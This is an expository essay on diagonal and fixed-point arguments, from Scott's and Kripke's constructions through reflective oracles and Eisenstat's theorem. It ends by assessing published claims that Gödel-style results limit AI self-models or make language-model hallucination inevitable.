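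Every continuous function f has a row in this table. Let a be the set of all instructions "output n once the input contains u" for which n belongs to f(u). On input b, this set outputs n exactly when n belongs to f(u) for some finite part u of b. Because f is continuous, that happens exactly when n belongs to f(b). A function can have more than one row. For example, {14} represents the function that always outputs {4}, and so does the set of all instructions that output 4, whatever their condition.

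The table is also continuous, since each output depends on one instruction in a and finitely many numbers in b. The table of polynomials failed this requirement because it was not itself a polynomial. Scott's table meets all of Lawvere's conditions, so every continuous function from sets to sets has a fixed point.

### What happens to negation

The natural counterpart of negation replaces a set with its complement, the numbers it leaves out. No set equals its own complement, so this map would bring back the contradiction if it were continuous. It is not, because adding 3 to the input removes 3 from the output. Scott chose this notion of continuity, which uses only "positive information", over a more familiar one that would have made the complement map continuous.

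The model still contains a weaker form of negation. If {1} means yes and {0} means no, the set {3, 4} swaps them, because 3 is the code for "output 0 once the input contains 1" and 4 is the code for "output 1 once the input contains 0". The swap has two fixed points: the empty set, which Scott reads as "undefined", and {0, 1}, which gives both answers at once. The model therefore contains a description whose answer about itself equals its own opposite. It gives either no answer or both, much as a program that returns one minus its own result never halts.

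This works only because no permitted function can react to the absence of input. An instruction can wait for a 1 to arrive, but it can't establish that nothing ever will. A function that outputs {1} for the empty input and {0} for every other input is not continuous, because adding a number to the empty input would remove the 1 from the output. Another program can, however, read a printed "don't know" and respond to it. Panigrahy and Sharan's program halted whenever the system did not answer that the program would halt.

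### Fixed points by successive approximation

Scott also gives a method for reaching the smallest fixed point of any continuous function f. The method starts with the empty set, applies f repeatedly, and collects every number that appears. For example, suppose f outputs 0 and also n + 1 for every n in its input. The stages after the empty set are {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on, which together contain all the whole numbers.

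Let M be the collection of all numbers that appear at some stage. If n belongs to f(M), then by continuity n belongs to f(u) for some finite part u of M. Some stage contains all of u, so n appears in the next stage and hence in M. Conversely, each number in M comes from applying f to some stage, and so belongs to f(M). Hence f(M) = M. Any other fixed point contains the empty set, so it contains f of the empty set and, by the same reasoning, every later stage. M is therefore the *least fixed point*. If f adds the number 0 to its input set, every set that contains 0 is a fixed point, and the method gives {0}.

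The same method gives a meaning to definitions that refer to themselves. The definition of the factorial function, 0! = 1 and n! = n × (n − 1)!, itself uses factorials. Higuchi starts with a function that has no values and applies the definition repeatedly. The first step gives 0! = 1, and the next two add 1! = 1 and 2! = 2. After k steps, the function has the correct value for every number below k, and the least fixed point is the whole factorial function.

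Some circular definitions never produce a value. No value of f(n) can satisfy f(n) = f(n) + 1, so successive approximation leaves f undefined. It also leaves f undefined when the definition is f(n) = f(n), even though every function satisfies that equation.

### A language with its own truth predicate

Tarski's theorem assumes that every sentence is true or false. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, gave up that assumption and constructed a language whose word "true" applies to its own sentences. The word is true of some sentences, false of others and undefined for the rest. For compound sentences, Kripke mainly uses rules due to Kleene:

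- "Not A" has the opposite value to A, or no value if A has none.
- "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, even if the other has no value. It is false if both parts are false.
- "Everything is F" is true if every instance is true, and false if at least one instance is false.

In all other cases, the compound has no value.

The construction begins with "true" undefined for every sentence. "Snow is white" already has a value, because it doesn't contain the word "true". At the next stage, "true" applies to "snow is white", so "'Snow is white' is true" becomes true, and so on. Kripke's example "Some sentence printed in the *New York Daily News*, October 7, 1971, is true" becomes true once "true" applies to any sentence printed there. Under Kleene's rules, defining "true" for more sentences never changes a value that a sentence already has.

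Unlike Scott's approximations, Kripke's may have to continue past all the finite stages, because a sentence beginning with "everything" can depend on infinitely many others. Kripke collects the results of the finite stages and carries on from there. The process must end, since the language would otherwise run out of sentences. At the end, A and "A is true" always have the same value, or neither has one. Kripke calls a sentence *grounded* if it has a value in this least fixed point. The construction defines truth but gives no procedure for finding it, since the grounded truths include every truth of arithmetic, and no program can list all of those.

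Let L be the liar sentence, "L is not true". L can gain a value only after "L is true" has one, and "L is true" can gain a value only after L has one, so neither ever gets a value. Starting with some ungrounded sentences already labelled true or false can lead to other fixed points, but none of them gives L a value. If L were true, "L is true" would also be true, which would make L false. Kripke calls sentences that have no value in any fixed point *paradoxical*, which distinguishes them from sentences that are merely ungrounded.

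| Sentence | Least fixed point | Other fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| "'Snow is white' is true" | true | true in all |
| "This sentence is true" | no value | true in some, false in others |
| "Either this sentence or its negation is true" | no value | true in some, false in none |
| "This sentence is not true" | no value | no value in any |

Whether a sentence is grounded can depend on the facts. Suppose John Dean asserts that everything Richard Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same of Dean. In Tarski's approach, each language can describe truth only for languages below it, so the two men cannot both be talking about each other's assertions, but in Kripke's construction they can. If Dean has said something else about Watergate that is true, Nixon's assertion is false. If everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is also false, Dean's assertion is true.

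Kleene's rules also leave "L or not L" without a value. Kripke considers Bas van Fraassen's alternative, which counts a sentence as true if it is true under every way of filling the gaps. "L or not L" is then true, although neither half is. One can also restrict which ways of filling the gaps are admissible. *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (2025) points out that a useful fixed point then requires a guarantee that at least one admissible way remains at every stage.

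### The revenge objection

The construction never makes L true, but speakers of Kripke's language cannot state this, because the sentence "L is not true" is L itself, which has no truth value. Nor can they use "L is neither true nor false". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) shows that, under the theory's own rules, this is equivalent to "L is both true and false". Philosophers call this kind of problem *revenge*, because the notions that solve one paradox create another.

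Lawvere's theorem explains why the problem is hard to remove. Kripke's construction can also provide a satisfaction predicate, and hence a table with a row for every formula with one free variable. This causes no contradiction because ordinary negation leaves "no value" unchanged. But a stronger negation, which makes true sentences false and all others true, is Yanofsky's fixed-point-free map on three values, so the language cannot express it. Adding more values would not help, since some map would still change every value.

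Kripke admitted that one must step outside the language to describe the status of the liar sentence L, and wrote that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains. One response is to "close off" the word "true" by making it false of every sentence that lacks a value. Speakers can then correctly assert that L is not true. But that assertion is L, so L is now true in the ordinary sense, even though the language's word "true" does not apply to it, because the word covers only truth in the language as it was before the change. Kripke suggests that the original construction models how people use "true" before they reflect on where their judgements of truth come from. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as an account of everyday speech, but it gives up on a language that can express everything.

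Other philosophers have tried to avoid that concession:

- Vann McGee, Terence Parsons and Scott Soames argue in effect that the liar's failure to be true is a further fact, which the word "true" does not have to express.
- Hartry Field adds the word "determinately", so that one can state that L is not determinately true. This allows a new sentence, "This sentence is not determinately true", which Field handles with a stronger sense of "determinately", and so on without end.
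- Graham Priest holds that L is both true and false, and changes the rules of logic so that a contradiction no longer implies everything. Speakers can then state the liar's status, but critics reply that they cannot state that an ordinary sentence is true and not also false.
- Tyler Burge and others hold that "true" changes its meaning with context. L is not true in the sense that it uses, but it is true in a wider sense that becomes available once someone has reasoned about it.

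Murzi and Rossi report in *Generalised Revenge* that Field, Priest and Jc Beall reject the stronger negation as incoherent. Field also says that a single notion uniting all the senses of "determinately" would be "ultimately unintelligible". Yet anyone who accepts ordinary set theory can define the stronger negation for Kripke's three values in one line. Anyone who calls it unintelligible must therefore also deny that Kripke's model, which comes from ordinary set theory, literally describes truth. According to Murzi and Rossi, some defenders treat such models as mere tools.

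Murzi and Rossi try to state the objection without relying on any such model. Philosophers who weaken logic to handle the liar still want classical logic for mathematics and science, so they need to separate the sentences for which it is safe from those for which it leads to absurdity. Murzi and Rossi argue that none of the main theories can add natural rules for "paradoxical" and "unparadoxical" without proving every sentence. Lucas Rosenblatt replied that their rules are not so natural, and that these theories can express adequate notions of paradoxicality. Murzi (2021), in *Revenge*, answers that this splits paradoxicality into fragments, much as Tarski split truth. *Dissolving the Paradoxicality Paradox* defends theories that use Kleene's rules, arguing that no reading of "is paradoxical" makes both rules behind Murzi and Rossi's paradox hold for every sentence, though which rule fails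 depends partly on how one understands the term.

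## Self-prediction with probabilities

Kripke's construction leaves the liar sentence without a truth value. When a program does the opposite of what is predicted, another solution is to predict a probability. Suppose a device can report whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above or below a given number. A program can have its own code, so it can query the device about itself. It could then query whether it outputs 1 with probability above or below 1/2, and output 0 if the answer is "above" and 1 if the answer is "below".

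If the device always answers "above", the program always outputs 0, and the answer is wrong. If it always answers "below", the program always outputs 1, and the answer is wrong again. But the device can also answer at random. If it answers "above" with probability t and "below" otherwise, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − t. When t is 1/2, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong because the true probability lies on the boundary. Swapping the outputs 0 and 1 has no fixed point, but the corresponding map on probabilities, which sends t to 1 − t, has a fixed point at 1/2.

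### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, turned this idea into a general definition. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that programs can consult while they run. The programs can also flip coins, and they may ask about programs that consult the same oracle. The oracle is *reflective* if it obeys three rules for every fraction p and every program M that is certain to halt with output 0 or 1:

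- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers "above".
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers "below".
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The oracle draws each answer independently, so a program that asks the same question twice at the threshold may get two different answers.

A device that reported exact probabilities could not exist. A program could query the device for the probability that the program itself outputs 1, then output 1 if the reported number was at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. It would always give the same output, so the correct number would have to be 0 or 1, but reporting either would make the program output the opposite. With a reflective oracle, a program can narrow down a probability to any precision by querying one threshold after another, but it can never establish that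 the probability is exactly 1/2.

The rules don't fully determine how the oracle treats programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 20%, outputs 0 with probability 50%, and otherwise never halts. The oracle then treats it as a program that outputs 1 with some fixed probability between 20% and 50%.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The existence proof starts from a complete guess about how the oracle and all the programs behave. The guess gives each question a probability that the oracle answers "above", and each program a probability that it outputs 1. The next step is to correct the guess.

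1. For a question about M and p, compare the number guessed for M with p. If it is greater, the corrected probability of "above" is 1. If it is smaller, the corrected probability is 0. If they are equal, every number from 0 to 1 is an acceptable correction.
2. For a program that has halted, the corrected number is its output.
3. For a program that is still running, look one step ahead. After an ordinary step, use the number guessed for the program in its new state. After a coin flip or a question to the oracle, average the numbers for the possible new states, weighted by their probabilities.

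A guess describes a reflective oracle if it is one of its own acceptable corrections. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps that send each point to a set of points, guarantees that such a guess exists. The theorem requires each set of corrections to be convex, meaning that any average of two acceptable corrections is also acceptable. It also requires that if a sequence of guesses and their corrections both converge, the limit of the corrections is an acceptable correction of the limit of the guesses. Both requirements hold because the oracle can answer randomly at the threshold. As the number guessed for M rises past p, the correction jumps from 0 to 1, and the values permitted at p fill the gap. Without those values, the oracle would have the same problem as the car park, where a sudden jump made every forecast wrong.

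For the program that does the opposite, let t be the guessed probability of "above" and v the guessed probability that the program outputs 1. The correction replaces v with 1 − t, and replaces t with 1 if v is above 1/2 or 0 if v is below 1/2. The only guess consistent with the correction is t = v = 1/2.

### Probabilities for sentences

In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky and others used Kakutani's theorem in a similar way for truth. They considered a theory that assigns a probability to every sentence of its language, including sentences about those probabilities. By Tarski's theorem, the theory cannot define truth for its own sentences, so they set a weaker condition. Whenever the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two fractions, the theory must assign probability 1 to the statement that it does. They proved that some assignment of probabilities meets this condition.

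Let G be a sentence equivalent to "the probability of G is less than 1/2". If G's probability were less than 1/2, the theory would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. If it were greater than 1/2, the theory would assign G probability 0, which is also a contradiction. G's probability must therefore be exactly 1/2. The theory assigns probability 1 to this value being within any given positive margin of 1/2, however small, but only probability 1/2 to its being less than 1/2. A reflective oracle similarly keeps exact values hidden by answering at random, but programs that consult the oracle receive its answers as they run, so they can use them to make decisions.

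### Garrabrant's problem

Reflective oracles are about programs, but a similar question arises for agents in general. Suppose an agent must choose between actions A and B, and its policy gives a probability of choosing A for each thing it might observe. McCallum describes the case that interested the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI safety, in which the agent observes another agent. The possible observations are then the agents themselves, so if X is the space of agents, a policy is a function from X to the numbers from 0 to 1. It seems reasonable to consider only continuous policies, which respond similarly to similar agents, and to expect similar agents to have similar policies.

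In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the institute, asked whether some space X has a continuous map *onto* the set of continuous functions from X to [0, 1]. In such a space every continuous policy belongs to some agent, so the representation table described earlier has a row for every continuous function. If no such space exists, any theory of agents that reason about agents like themselves must leave out some of the ways they could respond to one another.

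The usual diagonal argument does not rule out such a space, because it requires a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself that moves every point, and no such map exists. If the answers were positions on a circle, a quarter turn would move every point, so no such X could exist. Garrabrant also noted that, given a positive answer, the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem would follow directly from Lawvere's.

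A stronger demand, that X be an exact copy of its own space of policies, is impossible to meet. Lawvere's proof would then give every continuous map g from [0, 1] to itself a fixed point that varied continuously with g. But the map that adds s to its input and cuts off the result at 0 and 1 has 1 as its only fixed point when s is slightly positive, and 0 when s is slightly negative, so any choice of fixed point has to jump as s passes through 0.

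Mathematicians working on the original problem soon found partial negative results. Suppose X has a notion of distance and, for any desired accuracy in the table's answers, a single accuracy in the inputs is enough everywhere. If X has distinct points arbitrarily close together, one can construct a policy that needs more accurate inputs than the table does, so it cannot be a row. If all the points are at least some fixed distance apart, every function on X is continuous, and Cantor's theorem applies. Another result rules out lines, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts, as well as countable unions of them.

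McCallum's 2020 preprint gives a negative answer for every space X whose continuous functions to [0, 1] form an exponential. Lawvere's proof is constructive, so if the map from agents to policies existed, one could use it to compute a fixed point of any continuous map on the interval. McCallum then looks for a continuous map with no fixed point in a restricted collection of numbers that is closed under computation.

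This last step does not work for the interval. *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) recalls that such maps exist for a square, but on the interval, the repeated halving that finds a correct public forecast also computes a fixed point of g. If some midpoint is a fixed point, the search is over. If none is, a sufficiently accurate calculation will always show which half to keep. Any collection of numbers that is closed under computation and contains a description of g therefore also contains a fixed point of g, so the preprint's proof leaves Garrabrant's question open.

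McCallum also gives a positive result for spaces with two notions of closeness. Every continuous policy can belong to some agent if agents count as similar under a stricter standard when they act than when others observe them. The agents in this construction are uncountably long strings of 0s and 1s, which McCallum concedes may be too many for practical purposes. Higuchi adds that deriving Brouwer's theorem this way requires a further condition that the existence of a continuous map onto the policies does not guarantee.

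### Eisenstat's theorem

*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (Eisenstat, 2017) replaces continuity with computability. For a fixed reflective oracle O, a function g from whole numbers to [0, 1] is *O-computable* if some program with access to O always halts with output 0 or 1 and, on input n, outputs 1 with probability g(n). Its theorem is that an O-computable table exists with a row for every O-computable function.

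Ordinary computability allows no such table for total functions, because no program can filter out the programs that sometimes run forever. Eisenstat instead converts every program i into a program τ(i) that always halts. On any input, τ(i) is at least as likely as i to output 0, and at least as likely to output 1. If i halts with certainty, neither probability can increase without the other decreasing, so τ(i) has the same probabilities as i.

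The conversion is a search by repeated halving. Program τ(i) starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and queries the oracle on whether i outputs 1 with probability above or below the midpoint. It then flips a fair coin. On heads, it stops and outputs 1 for "above" or 0 for "below". On tails, it repeats the procedure with the upper half of the interval after "above" or the lower half after "below". For a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the first five rounds are as follows.

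| Interval | Midpoint | Oracle's answer | Output if heads | Probability of stopping in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | below | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | above | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | below | 0 | 1/8 |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.3125 | below | 0 | 1/16 |
| 0.25 to 0.3125 | 0.28125 | above | 1 | 1/32 |

The rounds that output 1 have a total probability of 1/4 + 1/32 so far, or about 0.28, and later rounds bring it to 0.3. Since τ(i) has an even chance of stopping in each round, it runs forever with probability zero. Random answers at a threshold don't change the probability that τ(i) outputs 1. If i outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the first answer may be "above" or "below", and all later answers are the opposite of the first. In both cases τ(i) outputs 1 with probability 1/2.

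Let E(i, n) be the probability that τ(i) outputs 1 on input n. This table is O-computable, and every O-computable function is one of its rows. The flipped diagonal, 1 − E(n, n), is also O-computable, because a program can run τ(n) on n and flip the output. It is therefore some row k of the table, so E(k, k) = 1 − E(k, k), which gives E(k, k) = 1/2.

Eisenstat uses the table to prove Brouwer's theorem by Lawvere's method, but notes that the proof is circular because the oracle's existence depends on Kakutani's theorem. In a stronger form of the result, for any O-computable rule that assigns a policy to each code, some program has exactly the policy that the rule assigns to its own code. For example, suppose the rule assigns to code n the policy "choose A on observing n, and B otherwise". Then some program chooses A when it observes its own code and B when it observes anything else.

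Eisenstat expected one could turn the argument into a theorem about a suitable cartesian closed category. Bauer and Hanson have since constructed a category with a very similar property. It is a *topos*, a category rich enough to do mathematics in, though some standard rules of logic fail in this one. Inside it, a map from the whole numbers covers all functions from the whole numbers to [0, 1]. The whole numbers therefore have the property Garrabrant asked for, and Brouwer's theorem follows directly from Lawvere's.

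The construction uses a sequence μ(0), μ(1), μ(2), … of numbers between 0 and 1, discovered by Joseph Miller. If program n computes the same number between 0 and 1 from every encoding of the sequence, that number is μ(n). For instance, if program n computes 1 − μ(n), then μ(n) must be 1/2. A program can still use the diagonal method to compute a number that differs from every entry, but the result depends on the encoding, much as a program's output can depend on a reflective oracle's random answers. Bauer and Hanson use a generalization of Kakutani's theorem to prove that Miller's sequence exists.

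### What the oracles cost

No program can compute the answer probabilities of a reflective oracle. If one could, another program could take n, calculate E(n, n) to within 0.1, and output 0 if the result was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. This program would give a fixed output for every n, so it would have a row k in the table, with E(k, k) equal to 0 or 1. But on input k it would output 0 if E(k, k) was 1, and 1 if E(k, k) was 0, which is a contradiction. A program that only consults the oracle avoids this contradiction because the oracle's answers can be random.

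The rules for a reflective oracle do not always determine its answers. The table shows what three programs can do after querying the oracle about whether they output 1 with probability above or below 1/2.

| Program's output | Consistent probabilities of outputting 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 after "above", 1 after "below" | 1/2 |
| 1 after "above", 0 after "below" | 0, 1/2 or 1 |
| 1 after either answer | 1 |

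The program in the second row does what the oracle predicts, and different reflective oracles can predict different things. The same is true in games. Fallenstein and colleagues describe agents that ask the oracle which of two actions has the higher expected reward, then take that action. If the two are equally good, they follow the oracle's random answer. Such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that leads to it. Two drivers who only want to keep to the same side of the road might both keep left, both keep right, or both choose at random. The definition of a reflective oracle does not favour the first two outcomes, which are safer.

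Even a correct probability may reveal little about what a program will do. The oracle can tell us only that the defiant program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, so anyone guessing its next output will still be wrong half the time. For a calculator that always returns the same answer, the oracle's prediction is as informative as a definite one.

### Approximating the oracle

Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*. A program can produce guesses that converge to each of the oracle's answer probabilities, but it never shows how far off the current guess is. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved this in 2016 for programs with two possible outputs. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) extended the result to any finite number of outputs in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They also point out that not every reflective oracle is limit-computable,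 because an oracle can treat a program that never halts as if it had any output probabilities, including ones that no program can approximate.

The main application of reflective oracles is a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Players who learn about each other by updating probabilities can come to predict each other if each initially gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class. If players consider all computable strategies, for example, their own best responses may not be computable. The strategies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle form a class that meets this requirement. This class also contains limit-computable strategies that let players approach a Nash equilibrium even if they start without knowing the rules of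 the game.

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that several plausible conditions on such a class cannot all hold together. The oracle's class avoids this result because it violates the condition that every random strategy has a deterministic strategy close to it. One counterexample is the strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about the tth program's action and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy comes from a program with some number t, and in round t it takes an action that the counterexample never takes.

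### Agents that predict themselves

Wyeth and colleagues also apply the oracle to an agent that is uncertain about its own future actions. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI considers every computable environment and plans all its future actions. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant, Self-AIXI, that replaces this planning with self-prediction. It predicts its own later actions as it would another agent's, then picks the present action with the highest expected reward. Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's real policy was among those it considered possible, but did not construct a class of policies for which this was true. It is true for the policies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle. However, the original argument that Self-AIXI comes to act optimally also requires a condition that no one has proved for any such class.

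A more basic difficulty is that all the agents must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate people or machines, though more sensible for an agent that predicts itself. They speculate that members of a common culture, or parts of a single mind, might also share one. The objection seems right to me only in part for self-prediction, since

 a single agent can at least use one approximation throughout, whereas two agents that approximate different oracles may each expect a different equilibrium.

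*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a related approach for agents that are part of the universe they predict. It defines an oracle that supplies a general-purpose predictor to programs describing universes, including universes whose inhabitants use that same predictor. The oracle must be consistent with its own effects, and the paper proves that such an oracle exists.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) examines how well a predictor of this kind learns. Solomonoff induction is an idealized prediction method that considers every program that might have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Its forecasts are only limit-computable, so a process that reacts to them may not be among its hypotheses. Adding an ordinary, non-random oracle that can compute the forecasts does not help, because programs with that oracle still cannot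 compute the best predictor for the enlarged set of hypotheses. With a reflective oracle, the hypotheses include the best predictor itself and any process that a program can compute from its forecasts.

This makes a difference for sequences that follow a rule only part of the time. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that if someone uses the standard Solomonoff predictor's forecasts to choose the odd bits, the predictor may never settle on the rule for the even ones. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor always does, by comparing it with a modified copy that applies the rule to the even bits and otherwise makes the same forecasts. The copy is one of the predictor's own hypotheses, which limits how far it can ever outperform the predictor.

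Kusum also proves that the predictor's forecasts are *calibrated* on every sequence, meaning that if it makes forecasts close to 70% infinitely often, about 70% of those events happen in the long run. This holds even against an opponent who reads each forecast and always produces the bit that the predictor considers less likely. If infinitely many forecasts put the probability of a 1 below 40%, every one of those bits would be a 1, and the forecasts would not be calibrated. The same reasoning applies to forecasts above 60%, and to any other margin around 50%. The forecasts against such an opponent therefore converge to 1/2, the same probability that a reflective oracle has to give the program that does the opposite.

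## Whether the theorem applies to AI systems

Reflective oracles avoid the contradiction by changing what counts as an answer. Sceptics doubt that most real systems meet the conditions of such theorems. In his 2006 commentary, Lawvere wrote that scientists had always suspected that the publicity around Gödel's theorem hid an agenda to bring back belief "as a substitute for science". The 1969 paper leaves open whether the fixed-point theorem has applications in the theory of computable functions.

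The Swedish logician Torkel Franzén examined many misuses of Gödel's theorem in his 2005 book, *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse*. The theorem applies only to formal theories with axioms and rules of inference, so it does not show that the Bible or a constitution must be incomplete, as some people have claimed. Franzén also pointed out that if a theory of physics includes arithmetic, Gödel's theorem shows only that its arithmetical part is incomplete. The theory might still answer every question about the physical world.

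The case against applying these theorems to AI is similar. Lawvere's theorem is about tables meant to match every function of some kind at every input, and nobody builds AI models to do that. Gödel's theorem limits perfect reasoners as well as careless ones, so it cannot explain why one model makes more mistakes than another. We can test this case by trying to identify the descriptions, answers, table and fixed-point-free map in published claims about AI.

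### Language models as formal theories

In *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, Fabio Buono argues that no AI system can originate the theorem that states its own limits, although it can understand the theorem if given it. Buono treats a language model as a set of rewriting rules, one for each context. Each rule adds the most probable next token, or piece of text, according to the model. A version of Gödel's argument then applies to any such system that never contradicts itself and can encode statements about its own rules.

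A language model on its own does not meet the second condition. Its contexts have a maximum length, so the rules can generate only finitely many texts, but even a weak theory of arithmetic proves infinitely many sentences, such as 0 = 0, 1 = 1 and 2 = 2. Buono grants that practical models probably fail this condition and that a model may contradict itself from one prompt to the next.

A formal theory also contains every consequence of its axioms, so if it proves A and "A implies B", it proves B. A model that has written both sentences may never write B, or may write its negation. We could extend a model's outputs to include all their logical consequences, but if the outputs contradict one another, the resulting theory would prove every sentence.

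Buono's conclusion fails even for theories that meet the conditions. The proof of the second incompleteness theorem shows that Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove "if PA is consistent, then PA's Gödel sentence has no proof in PA". A program that lists PA's theorems will therefore eventually print this statement of PA's limits without outside help, though PA cannot prove that it is consistent and so cannot drop the condition.

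Buono combines a language model with a proof checker such as Lean to get around the model's weakness. Gödel's theorem applies to the theory that Lean implements. If that theory is consistent, there is an arithmetical sentence that it can neither prove nor refute, however good the model is at searching for proofs. But mathematicians who use Lean face the same limit, and Buono accepts that it is not special to AI. Buono also warns that an attacker could exploit such a sentence to make the system produce incorrect results. This doesn't follow, because a sound checker won't certify a result without a valid proof.

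In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible but false text. They treat models as complex formal systems, which cannot prove their own consistency, and conclude that logical contradictions in the models' output are unavoidable. But the theorem cannot explain contradictions, because it applies only to consistent theories. PA, for example, is consistent as far as anyone knows, even though it cannot prove this.

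Checking an answer is also much easier than proving a theory consistent, because an answer is a finite text, while a consistency proof has to cover infinitely many derivations. In one of the survey's examples, a model's output introduces a description of Joe Biden's record as president, then attributes to him tariffs from Donald Trump's term. Anyone who knows when the two men were in office can spot the mistake.

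Li and colleagues also argue from the halting problem that a model cannot determine in advance when to stop and might generate text forever. But operators set a maximum length, and although the halting problem rules out a single method that works for all programs, it does not rule out a correct answer about one model. They also point out that a model picks each token before generating the rest of the answer, so it may start a sentence that it cannot finish truthfully. This is a more plausible cause of contradictions, and it does not depend on Gödel's theorems.

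### The missing diagonal of a self-model

The technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack argues in *Scaling Doesn’t Fix the Self-Model Problem* that no amount of scaling or training can give an AI system a complete model of itself. Let s(a, b) be the answer that system a gives for input b, and let f be a map that changes every answer. Then the function d(a) = f(s(a, a)) differs from system a's answer on input a, so no system computes d. Spivack concludes that the same limit applies when a model reasons step by step about its own reasoning.

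The theorem is the contrapositive of Lawvere's theorem, and for yes-or-no answers it is Cantor's argument. It is correct, and Spivack links to a machine-checked proof. But such a proof cannot establish that a system needs to know the missing function.

Suppose we ask three models which of them have more than 100 layers, and all three answer correctly about themselves and each other.

| | about model 0 | about model 1 | about model 2 |
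|---|---|---|---|
| model 0's answers | **yes** | no | yes |
| model 1's answers | yes | **no** | yes |
| model 2's answers | yes | no | **yes** |
| missing function | no | yes | no |

The missing function differs from every row, as the theorem requires, and it is wrong about every model. So the models can have a "blind spot" in Spivack's sense even though all their answers in the table are correct.

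The missing function matters when it describes how systems actually behave. If each system predicts its own behaviour and then does the opposite, the flipped diagonal gives the correct answers, and no system can give all of them. For this to happen, the systems must react to their own predictions, like the customer who orders whichever drink they have just said they won't. The argument doesn't rule out a model correctly reporting how many layers it has, because that number does not depend on the model's answer.

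Scaling can also add any particular missing row. The larger table will lack some other row, but that row may interest no one.

Spivack supports the claim about scaling with a second theorem, that operations which preserve a system's "semantic type" cannot move it to a higher type. The theorem is close to true by definition. The claim about scaling depends on whether training a larger model preserves the system's type, which Spivack assumes it does.

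### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an influential diagonal argument about language models. It treats a model as a computable function that returns an output for every prompt. A "ground truth" function f gives the only correct output for each prompt, and a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it differs from f on at least one prompt. The proof has three steps.

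1. Take any set of models that a program can list. Number all the models in it, at all stages of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on.
2. Number all possible prompts as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. Let f(sᵢ) be the string that comes after hᵢ(sᵢ) in a fixed list of all strings. Then hᵢ is wrong about prompt sᵢ.

A variant makes f(sᵢ) differ from the outputs of models h₀ through hᵢ, so each model is wrong about all but finitely many prompts.

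The mathematics is sound, since replacing each string with the next one changes every string. But the proof judges answers by f, which need not match the facts. If prompt s₇ is "What is the capital of France?" and h₇ answers "Paris", then the correct answer according to f is whatever string comes after "Paris" in the list of strings. The theorem shows that for any such list of models, we can define a world in which they are all wrong, but it does not show that they are wrong in ours.

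The function f is computable, so some program always gives the correct output. By the paper's definition, that program is a language model that never hallucinates in the world of f, but it is not on the list. Xu and colleagues also prove that no single training procedure can learn every computable ground truth, but a model only has to learn the one that describes the facts. They acknowledge that their theorem does not cover models that get information from databases or other tools as well as from training examples.

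Their definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless it is the one correct output. In a later discussion, they allow a model to decline questions, and agree that a model that never answers will never hallucinate. They add that any model that answers a question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world. The same is true of people, because for any answer we can define a world in which it is wrong. A model could send multiplication problems to a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would hallucinate in a formal world where 12 × 12 is not 144, but its multiplication answers would be correct in the real world.

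Xu and colleagues also list specific tasks that exceed a model's computing time. For example, there are 2ⁿ strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, so a model whose running time grows only polynomially with n cannot write them all out when n is large. This limit comes from the number of strings, and the model can still output the true statement that the list is too long.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a stronger negative result and explain why it has little practical importance. They allow each prompt several acceptable outputs and show that, for some choice of acceptable outputs, every computable model fails on infinitely many prompts. But an infinite set of prompts can be very unlikely to come up. Suppose half of all prompts are one word long, a quarter are two words long, and so on. A model that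 fails on every prompt of more than 20 words fails on infinitely many prompts, yet fewer than one prompt in a million is that long.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, given some prior knowledge of how long prompts tend to be. Because they assume nothing about how the answers to different prompts are related, in the worst case the data would have to cover nearly all the prompts that users are likely to send.

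Their approach also deals with undecidable questions. For example, standard set theory can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. A model asked whether the hypothesis is true can acceptably answer that it is undecidable in standard set theory.

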